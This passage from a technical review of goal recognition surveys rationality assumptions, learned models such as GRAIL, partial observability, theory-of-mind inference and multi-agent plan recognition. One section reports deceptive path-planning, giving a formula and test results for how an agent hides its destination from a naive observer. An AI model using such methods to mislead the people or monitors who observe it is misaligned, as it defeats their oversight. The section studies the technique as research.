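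Pereira and colleagues replace the transition function with a neural network trained on past transitions. The actor's costs may be unknown too. *Goal Recognition over Imperfect Domain Models* (2020), a thesis on this work, reports only preliminary tests of learning the cost function as well, and leaves a full evaluation to future work. People don't have to write a learned model by hand, but it describes the environment as it was when someone collected the data. If they collected it before the dishwasher door opened, the model will contain the same error as the old Q-functions.

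### Random errors, habits and different costs

The observer needs a model of how the actor chooses as well as a correct map. Most methods assume that the actor is rational, but Masters and Vered found that some researchers use the word to mean perfectly optimal and others to mean only sensitive to cost. In both cases the costs are usually the observer's own. The assumption remains common. For example, the recogniser in *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners* (2026) gives a high probability to goals that are rational to pursue and a low one to the rest.

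A Boltzmann likelihood, in which behaviour is exponentially less probable the less efficiently it serves the goal, works well when errors are random. If a cook occasionally opens the wrong cupboard, the mistakes favour no particular goal, and the correct steps soon outweigh them.

An actor's habits repeat, so knowing them can help the observer infer the goal. In an example from *GRAIL*, a person may be walking to a grocery in the north-east or to work in the south-east. Two routes to the grocery are equally short, but the person habitually takes the one that goes north first, through a park. One day the person starts east. A Boltzmann likelihood gives equally short routes the same probability. Suppose it gives an eastward start a probability of 0.5 for either destination. If both destinations were equally likely beforehand, the observer cannot choose between them. If the observer knew that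 this person starts east on only 5 percent of trips to the grocery, the probability of work would be 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.05), or about 0.91. No value of β can produce this result, because β only scales differences in route length, and the two grocery routes are equally long.

An actor may also be perfectly efficient by a measure of cost that differs from the observer's. Suppose an airport passenger with a pushchair wants gate A and heads for the lift. Gate A is 2 minutes away by the stairs and 6 minutes away by the lift, while gate B is equally quick to reach with or without passing the lift. An observer who counts only minutes gets a cost difference of 4 for A and 0 for B, and with β = 1 gives B a probability of 0.97. Lowering β to 0.1 reduces this to 0.55, which still favours B. If carrying the pushchair up the stairs is as bad as a 20-minute walk, the true cost difference for A is 6 − 20 =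 −14, and with β = 1 A has a probability of 0.67. Lowering β allows for a less efficient actor, but it does not correct the observer's mistake about the passenger's costs.

Some failures come from limited planning. People lock themselves out of their houses, and an observer who assumes near-optimal behaviour might conclude that they wanted to be outside. *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (2021) represents actors as programs that can confuse a goal with a similar one, plan with too little effort or carry out an action wrongly. The observer can then treat a failed plan as evidence for the intended goal. The researchers compared their model with people's judgements on a locked-door puzzle and a block-stacking task.

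People do not seem to rely on optimality alone. *Towards Computational Modeling of Human Goal Recognition* cites experiments by Berkovitz in which people quickly and correctly recognised the goals of some motions that were far from optimal, but took longer over optimal ones.

The assumption of shared knowledge can be just as important. *Recognizing the Goals of Uninspectable Agents* compares two recognisers, PANDA and AToM. PANDA was slightly more accurate with perfect information, but as the researchers withheld information about the actor's internal workings, its accuracy dropped while AToM's stayed high.

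Tests can conceal these problems when one planner produces all the observed plans, because a recogniser may score well if it happens to have the same biases as that planner. *Removing Planner Bias in Goal Recognition Through Multi-Plan Dataset Generation* (2026) proposes using top-k planners to generate several plans for each problem.

### Growing confidence in an erratic actor

An observer who cannot explain the actor's behaviour should at least become less certain of the actor's goal. Masters and Sardina (2019), in *Goal Recognition for Rational and Irrational Agents*, prove that Ramírez and Geffner's 2010 formula can instead make the observer more certain.

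Wasted effort is hard to define when the goal is unknown. A cook who peels potatoes is wasting time if the goal is fried eggs, but not if it is boiled potatoes. Masters and Sardina therefore look for behaviour that is wasteful for every candidate goal, such as heating the oven when the choices are fried eggs, boiled potatoes and chicken soup.

Suppose that β is 1 and the cost difference is 0 for goal A and 2 for goal B. The likelihoods, 1 / (1 + exp(βΔ)), are 0.5 and 0.12, so A has a probability of 0.81. Then the actor walks in a circle, which adds 4 to both cost differences. The likelihoods fall to 0.018 and 0.0025, but the probability of A rises to 0.88, even though the circle contained no information about the goal. The 1 in the denominator reduces A's likelihood proportionally more than B's, because A's cost difference is smaller. This effect shrinks as both cost differences grow, so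 the probability of A rises.

Cost ratios have a different fault. After the actor has wandered enough, the most distant goal always ranks highest. Suppose one goal is 10 steps away and another is 5, and the actor walks in a circle of 20 steps back to the start. The ratio of the best cost to the cost with the observations is 10/30 for the distant goal and 5/25 for the near one, so the distant goal ranks higher. Masters and Sardina found this fault in a formula from Vered and Kaminka's work on navigation.

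Their remedy starts with a rationality measure:

RM = max c(g) / c(g, O), over all candidate goals g.

As before, c(g) is the lowest cost overall and c(g, O) the lowest cost with the observations included. The measure is 1 if the behaviour is optimal for at least one goal, and it falls only when the actor wastes effort whatever the goal is. It then replaces the fixed β:

P(g | O) ∝ exp(−RMᵏ · Δ_g),

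where k is a positive number that controls how quickly confidence drops. The new formula also omits the 1 in the denominator.

In one example, an actor sets off towards one of three goals and then keeps returning to the same spot. The table shows the probability of the most likely goal.

| Visit to the spot | 2010 formula, β = 0.1 | New formula, k = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0.42 | 0.98 |
| 2nd | 0.47 | 0.58 |
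| 3rd | 0.48 | 0.43 |
| 10th | 0.48 | 0.34 |

By the tenth visit, the new formula gives the three goals almost equal probabilities. In another example, the actor zigzags. With β = 1, the 2010 formula gives one goal a probability of 0.98 and, about six steps later, gives another goal 0.995. The new formula gives 0.63 and 0.60 at the same points.

The proofs are general, but the new formula improves only the confidence estimates. It always ranks the goals in the same order as the old one, so it would still predict gate B for the passenger with the pushchair.

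### Actors who exploit the assumption

The new formula also assigns full confidence to an actor who walks straight towards a decoy, because that behaviour is optimal for one of the candidate goals. Masters and Sardina had worked out how to plan such routes in *Deceptive Path-Planning* (2017). In their example, a convoy is taking an important person to one of five destinations while an observer waits to send an assassin to the right one. The convoy can simulate (suggest a false destination) or dissimulate (keep the true one ambiguous).

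They call a location deceptive if the true goal is not the single most likely one there. Their observer ranks destinations by the cost from the current location minus the cost from the start. Let a be the cost from the start to the true goal, b the cost from the start to a decoy, and d the cost between the two goals. On the shortest path between the goals, the scores are equal at a distance r from the true goal when

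r − a = (d − r) − b, so r = (d + a − b) / 2.

If the real goal and the decoy are each 10 steps from the start and 8 steps from each other, r is 4, so the actor can hide its destination until it is 4 steps away. With several decoys, the smallest r applies.

Masters and Sardina tested four deceptive strategies on 50 problems from computer game maps, each with three candidate goals besides the real one. They checked whether the observer was still deceived at various points before the final stretch, where every path reveals the goal.

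| Strategy | Average path cost | Deceptive halfway | Deceptive at 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest path, no deception intended | 215.9 | 40% | 12% |
| Go to the decoy first | 375.2 | 100% | 100% |
| Go straight to the last deceptive point | 245.2 | 76% | 74% |
| The same, but lean towards the decoy | 245.6 | 72% | 70% |
| The same, but avoid all revealing locations | 248.7 | 100% | 100% |

The actor could deceive the observer in every problem by travelling only 15 percent further than necessary. A deceptive path need not look erratic, and it can be a shortest path if several goals lie in the same direction.

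The observer in these tests was naive, meaning it did not expect deception. A person would probably stop believing that the decoy was the goal when the actor walked past it, but the automated observer remained deceived until the final stretch. Masters and Sardina consider naivety reasonable for a first encounter but expect an observer who meets the same actor repeatedly to adapt. In 2021, Masters and Vered knew of no deception method built on goal recognition that assumed a suspicious observer.

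### Learning an actor's habits from demonstrations

Elhadad, Meneguzzi and Mirsky's *GRAIL*, presented at the AAMAS conference in May 2026, uses examples of real behaviour instead of assuming that the actor behaves optimally. For each candidate goal, the observer collects demonstrations, which are records of an actor pursuing that goal, and trains a policy to imitate them, so the policy goes through the park if the demonstrations do.

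The researchers tried three ways to train the policies:

- Behavioural cloning (BC) treats each recorded state as a question and the recorded action as the correct answer.
- Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) trains a second network to tell the demonstrations from the policy's own behaviour, while the policy learns to make them indistinguishable.
- Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL) learns a reward function that explains the demonstrations, together with a policy. The observer uses only the policy.

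Each goal's score is the average squared difference between the observed actions and the policy's actions, with a minus sign:

S_g = −(1/T) · Σ ‖π_g(s_t) − a_t‖²

T is the number of observed actions, and the observer chooses the goal with the highest score. This requires no planning or simulation during recognition.

The researchers tested their policies in two environments. They compared the policies with GRAQL in the 9-by-9 grid from the earlier GRAQL results, where the actor turns, moves forward or stays in place, and with DRACO on PandaReach, a simulated robot arm with four possible targets.

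The test of habits used two goals, to the north-east and south-east of the start. An obstacle made several routes to each goal equally short. The actor always went north and then east to reach the north-eastern goal, and east and then south to reach the south-eastern one. From the first 20 to 40 percent of the path, all three GRAIL versions recognised the goal every time, while GRAQL's F-score was about 0.3 to 0.5.

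The perfect scores are unsurprising, because this actor's first move reveals the goal to anyone who knows the habit. GRAQL's low score is harder to explain. The researchers point out that the eastward path starts on a shortest route to both goals, but this accounts for only half of the cases. A turn north is efficient only for the north-eastern goal, so accurate Q-functions should have led to the right answer there. The learner mostly practised the eastward routes during training, so its values for the northern one may have been poor. The test therefore shows that GRAIL can learn a habit, but it probably exaggerates how badly Q-functions must perform without that ability.

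In the other grid tests, GRAQL did worse with more goals and with unnecessary turns. The table compares GRAQL's average F-scores with those of the three GRAIL versions, as reported in the full version of *GRAIL*.

| Actor | Goals | Observed | GRAQL | BC | GAIL | AIRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra turns | 2 | 10% | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| Extra turns | 4 | 30% | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.80 |
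| Extra turns | 6 | 10% | 0.31 | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| Extra turns | 6 | 30% | 0.57 | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Shortest path | 2 | 10% | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| Shortest path | 6 | 10% | 0.51 | 0.37 | 0.58 | 0.53 |
| Shortest path | 6 | 30% | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.92 | 0.89 |

Behavioural cloning helped most when the actor wasted time and there were many goals. With six goals and 30 percent of the path observed, it scored 0.84 and GRAQL scored 0.57, although their 95 percent confidence intervals (0.71 to 0.96 and 0.38 to 0.76) overlap slightly. When the actor took a shortest path, GRAQL beat behavioural cloning in all nine combinations of number of goals and share of the path observed. An observer with good reason to expect efficient behaviour therefore gains little from behavioural cloning.

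On the robot arm, the observer saw only 2 percent of each movement, and the researchers added random noise to the actor's movements. Behavioural cloning did best at every noise level, with an F-score up to about 0.4 higher than DRACO's. The results without noise are unclear because the introduction describes GRAIL as equal to or slightly worse than the reinforcement learning method, while the results section reports that all versions of GRAIL surpassed DRACO.

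Training was quick once the demonstrations existed. In the grid, behavioural cloning used seven demonstrations per goal and took about 5 seconds to train for each. GAIL took about 60 seconds and AIRL about 240, compared with 300 for GRAQL. The arm required 150 demonstrations per goal, or 600 for the four targets. Only behavioural cloning works without a simulator, because GAIL and AIRL have to run their policies during training.

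These times do not include the work of producing the demonstrations. The researchers constructed the grid paths by hand and took the arm movements from an agent they had already trained by reinforcement learning. In a real kitchen, someone would have to record the cook preparing every meal several times and label each recording with the right goal. A different cook might have different habits and need new recordings. None of the tests used human behaviour, so they do not show how many demonstrations an observer would need to learn a person's habits.

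Each additional goal also needs its own demonstrations and policy. In *General Dynamic Goal Recognition*, Elhadad and Mirsky (2025) instead use a goal-conditioned policy, which takes the goal as an input, to adapt quickly when the tasks change.

GRAIL still depends on the transition function. The researchers tested it only with fixed dynamics and leave changing dynamics to future work. If all the recorded trips to the fridge went clockwise round the island, the policy for the fridge will predict a clockwise step even when the dishwasher door blocks the way. The cook's two steps anticlockwise would then count as evidence against the fridge being the goal, just as they did with the old Q-functions.

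## What goes wrong when the actor or the observer cannot see the whole state?

In their main tests of GRAQL, Amado and colleagues deleted some of the actor's steps, but the remaining ones showed the full state, and the actor always knew that state too. Good results there don't show that a method works when someone cannot see the whole state. The remedy depends on who lacks the information:

| Who lacks information | Example | What the observer needs |
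|---|---|---|
| The actor | The cook looks for eggs in the fridge, but the camera recorded somebody moving them | A model of what the actor believes |
| The observer | The cook can see into a covered pan, but the camera cannot | Probabilities for the states it cannot see |
| Each lacks something different | The cook sees into the pan but not behind the door, and the camera sees the reverse | Both |

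Masters and Vered identified a default assumption that the actor and the observer share one model. Under that assumption, the observer can ask what it would be trying to achieve if it acted the same way. That question is misleading when the actor knows less than the observer or knows different things.

### An actor who is wrong about the state

Suppose a robot on cell 3 of the five-cell corridor wants to fetch a parcel. The parcel is in a room at the right end, but the robot believes with probability 0.8 that the parcel is in a room at the left end. The robot can look into a room only from the cell next to it, cell 1 or cell 5. Its battery charger is also at the left end, and the candidate goals are "fetch parcel" and "charge battery". The observer can see everything, including the parcel.

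If the robot tries the correct room first, it reaches the parcel in two steps, which is worth 90. If it tries the wrong room first, it needs six steps, which is worth about 59. Given what the robot believes, the two first steps are worth

Left: 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 59 ≈ 83.8

Right: 0.2 × 90 + 0.8 × 59 ≈ 65.2.

The robot sensibly goes left. But the Q-function for "fetch parcel", learned with the parcel in the right-hand room, gives that step a value of 72.9, while the one for "charge battery" gives it 90. The observer concludes that the robot wants to charge its battery, and a second step to the left increases the gap from 17 to 51. A better camera or more training would not help, because the record is complete and both Q-functions are accurate.

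Q(s, a) depends on the true state, but the robot's choice depends on its belief b, a probability distribution over the possible states. A Q-function over beliefs, Q(b, a), can represent this dependence on belief. In the table, the policies are softmax with β = 0.1, and both goals are equally likely at the start.

| Q-function for the parcel | Chance of a step left if fetching the parcel | Chance of a step left if charging | Probability of "fetch parcel" after the step |
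|---|---|---|---|
| Over the true state | 0.15 | 0.85 | 0.15 |
| Over the robot's belief | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.51 |

The second answer is right because both goals require the same first two steps. The observer has to wait until the robot either charges at the left end or turns round.

MaxUtil would still rank charging higher, by 90 to 83.8. Uncertainty lowers a goal's Q-values just as distance does, so here too comparing policies works better than adding up values.

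### Planning over beliefs

Ramírez and Geffner's *Goal Recognition over POMDPs* (2011) extended their planning approach to partially observable Markov decision processes, or POMDPs. In their example, an actor is looking for item A, item B or both in three drawers. The actor initially believes that A is in drawer 1 with probability 0.6 and in drawer 2 with probability 0.4, and that B is in drawer 1, 2 or 3 with probabilities 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3. When the actor looks in the right drawer, it has a 20 percent chance of overlooking the item.

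The observer sees the actor open drawer 1, drawer 2 and then drawer 1 again. The last action looks pointless unless the observer keeps track of the actor's belief. After taking action a and seeing o, the actor updates the belief by Bayes' rule:

b′(s′) ∝ P(o | s′, a) · Σ P(s′ | s, a) · b(s),

where the sum is over the previous states s. If the actor wants A and fails to find it each time, the belief changes as follows:

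| Moment | A in drawer 1 | A in drawer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| After looking in drawer 1 | 0.23 | 0.77 |
| After looking in drawer 2 as well | 0.60 | 0.40 |

The two failures cancel out, so drawer 1 is again the best place to look. An actor who wanted B would more naturally start with drawer 2 and go on to drawer 3. From priors of 0.4 for A, 0.4 for B and 0.2 for both items, the method arrives at probabilities of 0.53, 0.31 and 0.16. This is only modest evidence for A, perhaps partly because the record can have gaps, so an actor looking for B might have opened other drawers unseen.

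To calculate such probabilities, a planner first works out V_G(b), the lowest expected cost of reaching goal G from belief b. The expected cost of starting with action a is then

Q_G(b, a) = c(b, a) + Σ P(o | b, a) · V_G(b′),

where c(b, a) is the expected cost of the action itself and the sum is over everything the actor might see next. The actor chooses actions with probability

P(a | b, G) ∝ exp(−β · Q_G(b, a)).

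The paper omits the minus sign from this formula, which would make the highest-cost actions the most likely. *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (2025) includes the sign in a similar formula.

The observer does not know what the actor saw in the drawers, so it simulates the possibilities for each candidate goal:

1. Start with the actor's initial belief and draw an action from the policy.
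2. Draw what the actor sees as a result, and update the belief.
3. Repeat until the simulated actor reaches the goal.
4. Run m such simulations and count how many contain the observed actions in the right order. If this number is m_O, the likelihood P(O | G) is about m_O / m.

If the record appears in 300 of 1,000 simulations for one goal and 100 of 1,000 for another, the first goal has a probability of 0.75, given equal priors. The simulations also fill the gaps in the record. But a record that appears in none of them gets a likelihood of 0, even if it is possible but rare. In the tests, results improved with more simulations and were good from about 1,000 per goal, provided β was high.

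The table shows the results with 10,000 simulations per goal.

| Domain | States | Goals | Recall, 30% of actions | Recall, 50% | Recall, 70% | Time per problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 2,304 | 3 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 25 s |
| Drawers | 3,072 | 3 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.93 | 39 s |
| Kitchen | 69,120 | 5 | 0.73 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 95 s |

In the kitchen domain, the actor has to search two cupboards for the ingredients of one of five dishes. When the observer saw 30 percent of the actions, it saw fewer than four on average. Precision was nearly the same as recall throughout, so ties do not explain the high scores.

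But the conditions favoured the method, because Ramírez and Geffner generated the observed actions from the same value functions that the recogniser used. Its model of the actor was therefore almost perfect. They also assume that the observer knows the actor's initial belief, how reliable its senses are, and everything else about its situation except the goal. In the corridor, the observer would have to know that the robot expects the parcel on the left with probability 0.8. They describe an extension that considers several possible initial beliefs, but leave to future work the case where the observer's model does not match the actor.

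### Inferring belief and desire together

When the observer does not know the actor's belief, each action is evidence about both the belief and the goal. Suppose the robot is equally likely to want the parcel or the charger. It is also equally likely to be 80 percent sure that the parcel is on the left or 80 percent sure that it is on the right. After one step to the left, with β = 0.1, the probabilities are:

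| | Expects the parcel on the left | Expects the parcel on the right |
|---|---|---|
| Wants the parcel | 0.32 | 0.05 |
| Wants to charge | 0.31 | 0.31 |

Charging (0.63) is now more likely than fetching the parcel (0.37). If the observer then finds an order for the robot to fetch the parcel, the probability that the robot expects it on the left rises from 0.64 to 0.86. An observer who inferred the goal and the belief separately would miss this connection.

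Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2011), in *Bayesian Theory of Mind*, built a model of this kind to explain how people understand each other. "Theory of mind" is psychologists' term for the ability to explain behaviour by beliefs and desires. In their example, a hungry student leaves his office to find lunch. Korean, Lebanese and Mexican food trucks visit the campus, but it has only two parking spots. The student can see the Korean truck in one spot, but a building hides the other. He walks past the Korean truck, finds the Lebanese truck behind the building and returns to the Korean one.

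People conclude that he wanted Mexican food and hoped to find the Mexican food truck behind the building. A recogniser that assumes he knows where the trucks are cannot explain the walk, because the truck he wanted most is absent.

The model represents the student as a POMDP agent who trades the pleasure of each meal against the cost of walking. Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017), in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, write the inference for a single action as

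P(B, D, P, S | A) ∝ P(A | B₁, D) · P(B₁ | P, B₀) · P(P | S) · P(B₀, D, S).

From right to left, the factors are the prior probability of the initial belief B₀, the desires D and the situation S; the chance that the student sees P in that situation; the chance that this changes his belief to B₁; and the chance that he then takes action A. On the left-hand side of the equation, B stands for both B₀ and B₁.

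In the 2011 experiment, 16 participants watched animations of such walks. They rated how much the student liked each truck and what he had expected to find behind the building. The researchers compared the average ratings with the predictions of the full model and two simpler ones. The table shows the correlations for the 54 animations that ended with the student eating.

| Model | Desires | Beliefs |
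|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.90 | 0.76 |
| The student knows where every truck is | 0.67 | 0.11 |
| The student never updates his belief | 0.61 | 0.39 |

Removing beliefs from the model also made its account of desires worse. The 2017 paper reports similar correlations of 0.91 for desires and 0.78 for beliefs across 73 scenarios. This may not be independent confirmation, since both papers describe 16 participants and 78 scenarios, five of them without a rational interpretation.

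The 2017 paper also tested a simple rule that predicted the ratings from the direction of the student's movement. It matched people's judgements about beliefs almost as well as the full model (0.77), but did worse on desires (0.62). The rule had ten weights fitted to the participants' answers, while the full model derived its predictions from general principles.

A second experiment in that paper hid the food carts from the participants, who saw only the actor's path. The actor could see only the carts in his line of sight. Participants used the points where he turned back to work out where the carts were, and their answers correlated at 0.91 with the full model, compared with 0.61 for the movement rule. The same approach can therefore handle an actor and an observer who see different things.

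These correlations measure how closely the model's inferences match people's. The animated student had no real desires or beliefs, so the experiments cannot show how often the model would be right about a real person.

Someone also has to decide which beliefs and desires are possible. *AutoToM* (2025) automates part of this work by proposing a model and adjusting it to the situation. If the actor sees only part of the state, the model becomes a POMDP.

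### An observer who has to look for the actor

If the actor knows the state but the observer does not, a Q-function over states is still a good model of the actor. The observer's difficulty is that it doesn't know which state's values to look up. It can instead keep a joint probability for every combination of state and goal, as in *Probabilistic Active Goal Recognition*:

j_t(s, g) ∝ P(o_t | s, u_t) · Σ P(s | s′, g) · j_{t−1}(s′, g).

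The sum predicts where an actor with goal g would be now, given each earlier state s′. The first factor adjusts this prediction using what the observer sees, o_t, from its position, u_t.

With this formula, an empty picture is also evidence. Suppose the robot in the corridor is equally likely to be heading for either end, and the observer's camera covers only cell 4. After one step, a robot heading right would be in cell 4 with probability 0.85, and a robot heading left with probability 0.15. If the camera shows nothing, the probability that the robot is heading for the left end rises from 0.5 to 0.85. A method that treats the empty picture as a missing observation would leave it at 0.5.

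An observer who can move can also choose where to look. *Active Goal Recognition* (Amato and Baisero, 2019) gives the example of a household robot that has to clean the bathroom, fetch food, and open the right door for a person who is about to leave. If the robot watched the person all the time, it would not get its chores done. The paper models the combined problem as a POMDP for the observer, with separate costs for doing the chores, watching the person and guessing the goal. It assumes that the person has full information.

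*Probabilistic Active Goal Recognition* leaves out the chores and rewards the observer only for information. The reward is Σ b(g)², the sum of the squared probabilities the observer assigns to the goals. It is 1/3 when three goals are equally likely and 1 when the observer is certain. The observer plans its movements with Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates possible sequences of movements and observations and picks the most promising next move.

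The researchers tested this in 10-by-10 and 20-by-20 grids. The observer could see a 5-by-5 area in front of it, except where obstacles blocked the view. The actor headed for one of three goals, following a cost map that the observer did not know, so its path could look inefficient. At the start, the actor was 3 cells away ("near"), 5 cells away ("medium"), or 7 cells away in the small grid and 10 in the large one ("far"). Each combination had 50 problems. The table shows how often the observer ended up assigning the true goal a probability above 0.5.

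| Observer | Small, near | Small, medium | Small, far | Large, near | Large, medium | Large, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moves at random | 24% | 12% | 18% | 28% | 16% | 12% |
| Searches for the actor, then follows | 66% | 46% | 34% | 54% | 24% | 16% |
| Goes to the actor's most likely position | 82% | 76% | 68% | 80% | 70% | 60% |
| Plans with tree search | 82% | 70% | 66% | 86% | 60% | 30% |

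Only the last two observers used the joint probabilities. The researchers also applied both inference methods to the same observations, to separate the effect of better inference from that of better movement. The joint probabilities did better in every configuration, largely because they use moments when the actor is out of sight.

The case for tree search is weaker. It never won clearly. Its lead in the large grid with a nearby actor was only three problems out of 50, and it did much worse when the actor started far away. In those problems it searched only about four steps ahead on average, which may be too few to find the actor. However, it doesn't need a special rule for each domain, such as "move towards the actor".

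The method assumes that being watched does not affect the actor. A cook might well act differently if a robot kept moving around the kitchen for a better view.

In *Active Inference via Incentive Design* (Wei, Shi and colleagues, 2025), the actor sees its own state perfectly, but the observer sees it through noise. The observer offers payments for certain actions so that different types of actor will behave differently, and it weighs the cost of the payments against the uncertainty that remains. In simulated grids, recognition was more accurate with these payments than with observation alone.

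### Actors with a memory

AI agents that cannot see the whole state often use a recurrent policy, a neural network with an internal memory called the hidden state, h. At each step, the network updates h using the current observation, and the updated h determines the next action. The policy is therefore π(a | h), but an observer's record of states and actions does not include h.

Suppose the parcel robot has such a policy. It goes left from cell 3, finds the left room empty, returns to cell 3 and goes right. It has taken opposite actions in the same cell, with the same goal and the parcel in the same place. A policy that depends only on the true state cannot predict both. If the observer trained that kind of policy on many such trips, the policy might learn that left and right are equally likely in cell 3, which would not help the observer identify the goal.

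Missing steps also do more damage here than in GRAQL, which scores each remaining step on its own. If the record doesn't show that the robot looked into the left room, the observer cannot tell why the robot did everything it did afterwards.

One solution is to treat a recurrent network's hidden state as if it were a belief about the environment's state. *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments* (Lambrechts, 2022) offers some support for this. As recurrent networks learned a Q-function, their hidden states became more closely related to the correct beliefs about the parts of the environment's state that mattered for the task, and less closely related to beliefs about irrelevant parts.

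*Hidden States as Value Gradients* (2026) argues that the hidden state needs to contain only the part of the belief on which the best action depends. For example, a robot that has only learned to charge its battery does not need to remember where the parcel is. An observer who assumes the robot has a full belief may attribute to it information that it never stored.

An observer with a copy of the network and a complete record of its inputs could recover the hidden state exactly by rerunning the network. If the record had gaps, or if only the actor could see some inputs, the observer would have to average over many possible histories, as Ramírez and Geffner do with their simulations. *Belief-State RWKV for Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2026) replaces the hidden state with an explicit estimate and a measure of its uncertainty. The memory is then easier to interpret for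 an observer who can look inside the network, but an observer who can only watch the agent still cannot see it.

### Learned methods since 2024

Amado and colleagues' 2024 survey of model-free goal recognition leaves partial observability and multiple agents out of its classification because existing research did not use them. Its main table does include a column for missing observations, which 18 of the 22 listed methods handle.

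*Multi-Agent Goal Recognition with Team- and Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Thomas, Ramos and Meneguzzi, 2026) begins to fill one of these gaps by using a learned policy to recognise the goals of several agents. But its observer sees the full state and every action, and partial observability is left for future work. *GRAIL* uses "low observability" in the older sense, to mean that the record has few steps.

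Doering, Malladi and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories*, come closer to solving the problem of actors with false beliefs. They simulated pedestrians who choose among 24 places, such as cafés, and may wrongly believe that some are closed. A neural network learns to infer each pedestrian's preferences from ten earlier walks. It infers beliefs by comparing these walks with five recent ones, because someone who has stopped going to a favourite café may think it has closed. The part of the network that predicts the destination receives only the inferred preferences, the inferred beliefs and the current path.

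This design lets the observer change an inferred belief and see how the prediction changes. When the researchers marked a place as closed in the pedestrian's belief, the predicted probability of the pedestrian going there fell, although they describe the effect as complex. The network predicted destinations better than networks trained without information about beliefs and preferences. It did about as well as a network that had the same training information but could use the earlier walks directly, so the separate beliefs mainly make the prediction easier to examine and adjust.

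The network learned from the true beliefs and preferences of the simulated pedestrians, which nobody can record for real people. It also handles only the 24 places and six types of preference chosen in advance. Each pedestrian's beliefs stay fixed, so the tests do not include an agent like the parcel robot, which looks into a room, discovers its mistake and turns back.

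## How can an observer work out which agents form a team and what each team wants?

When several agents act at once, the observer often does not know who is working with whom. Suppose one cook toasts bread while another gets out a lunch box. If each works alone, the first is probably making breakfast and the second a packed lunch. If they are working together, the toast may be for a sandwich that goes into the box. The observer therefore has to infer the teams and their goals jointly.

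A team partition divides the agents into teams so that each agent belongs to exactly one team, which may have a single member. A complete hypothesis consists of a partition and a goal for each of its teams. With three cooks and three candidate meals, the hypotheses are easy to count:

| Partition | Number of partitions | Ways to choose the meals | Hypotheses |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three cooks together | 1 | 3 | 3 |
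| A pair and a single cook | 3 | 3 × 3 = 9 | 27 |
| Three single cooks | 1 | 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 | 27 |
| Total | 5 | | 57 |

An observer watching cooks in a kitchen has to consider each way of dividing them into teams and each meal a team might be making. Two teams may choose the same meal, because two cooks can each make their own breakfast. With three possible meals, there are 57 combinations of teams and meals for three cooks, 309 for four and about 49 million for ten.

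### Covering the record with team plans

Banerjee, Kraemer and Lyle (2010), in *Multi-Agent Plan Recognition*, formalised the problem with a plan library. The observed actions form a table with a row for each time step and a column for each agent. Each plan in the library is a smaller table that lists what every team member does at every step. A plan fits wherever its actions match those of some of the agents, taken in any order, over consecutive time steps. The observer looks for a set of plans that covers every observed action exactly once. If several sets do so, the observer chooses the one with the highest total utility, where a plan's utility measures how plausible or important it is.

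Teams can change during the record. In the paper's example, four agents act for four steps. Agents 1 and 2 work together in the first step while agent 4 works alone. Agents 1, 2 and 4 then form a team for the remaining three steps. Agent 3 works alone throughout and carries out the same two-step plan twice.

Some earlier researchers stored plans only for single agents, not for teams, and assumed that all members of a team carry out the same plan. Banerjee and colleagues object that teammates often do different things, as when one cook chops and the other fries.

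*Branch and Price for Multi-Agent Plan Recognition* (Banerjee and Kraemer, 2011) gives an example that shows why the observer has to explain all the agents' actions together. Four robot arms are moving lettered blocks. Arms 1 and 2 seem to be spelling TAR, and arms 3 and 4 seem to be spelling AXE, but the actions of arms 2 and 3 would also spell TAX. The observer can reject TAX because, if arms 2 and 3 were a team, the actions of arms 1 and 4 would fit no plan, either separately or together.

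### Why the search is hard

Banerjee and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-complete. Solutions to such problems are quick to check, but nobody knows an algorithm that finds them quickly in every case.

The proof uses an NP-complete problem called exact cover. Given a set and a list of its subsets, the task is to choose subsets that together contain every element exactly once. Suppose there are six agents, and the plans in the library fit the teams {1, 2, 3}, {3, 4, 5} and {4, 5, 6}. The teams {1, 2, 3} and {4, 5, 6} include every agent exactly once. An observer who starts with {3, 4, 5} finds no plan for agents 1, 2 and 6 and has to try another team. With hundreds of overlapping teams, there may be a huge number of dead ends. Any exact cover problem can be turned into a recognition problem by giving each element its own agent and each subset its own team plan. A fast method for recognising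 teams would therefore also solve exact cover quickly. The result holds even if every team has exactly three members.

The same problem is easy with one agent, because the observer only has to cut a single sequence of actions into known pieces. Recognising one agent's plan can also be NP-complete, but then the difficulty comes from compact libraries, in which a few rules stand for an enormous number of plans. Banerjee and colleagues wrote out every plan in full and found that team recognition was still hard.

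The survey *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (2017) describes this result as a proof for a restricted version of the problem. Banerjee, Lyle and Kraemer (2015), in *The Complexity of Multi-Agent Plan Recognition*, extended the result to virtually all realistic ways of writing a plan library. They also showed that if the number of agents is fixed, the time needed grows only polynomially with the size of the library and the record. If the number of agents can vary, the problem is NP-complete even for a record of one time step.

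The 2010 paper uses branch and bound to search for explanations. The program builds each explanation one plan at a time and keeps the best complete one it has found. For each partial explanation, it estimates the final utility optimistically, assuming that the most valuable available plan will cover each remaining action. If even this estimate is below the best utility so far, the program abandons the partial explanation. Banerjee and colleagues tested this on 2,400 random problems with 20 agents and 100 time steps, and it tended to save more work when there were more possible explanations. They measured only the search effort, not how often the observer found the right teams.

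### Action models in place of team plans

The 2010 method needs a record without gaps and a library that covers everything the teams do. *Action-Model Based Multi-agent Plan Recognition* (Zhuo, Yang and Kambhampati, 2012) removed both requirements. Its program, DARE, needs action models (the action descriptions in a domain model), the initial state and a list of candidate goals. Each candidate goal describes the final state that all the agents bring about together.

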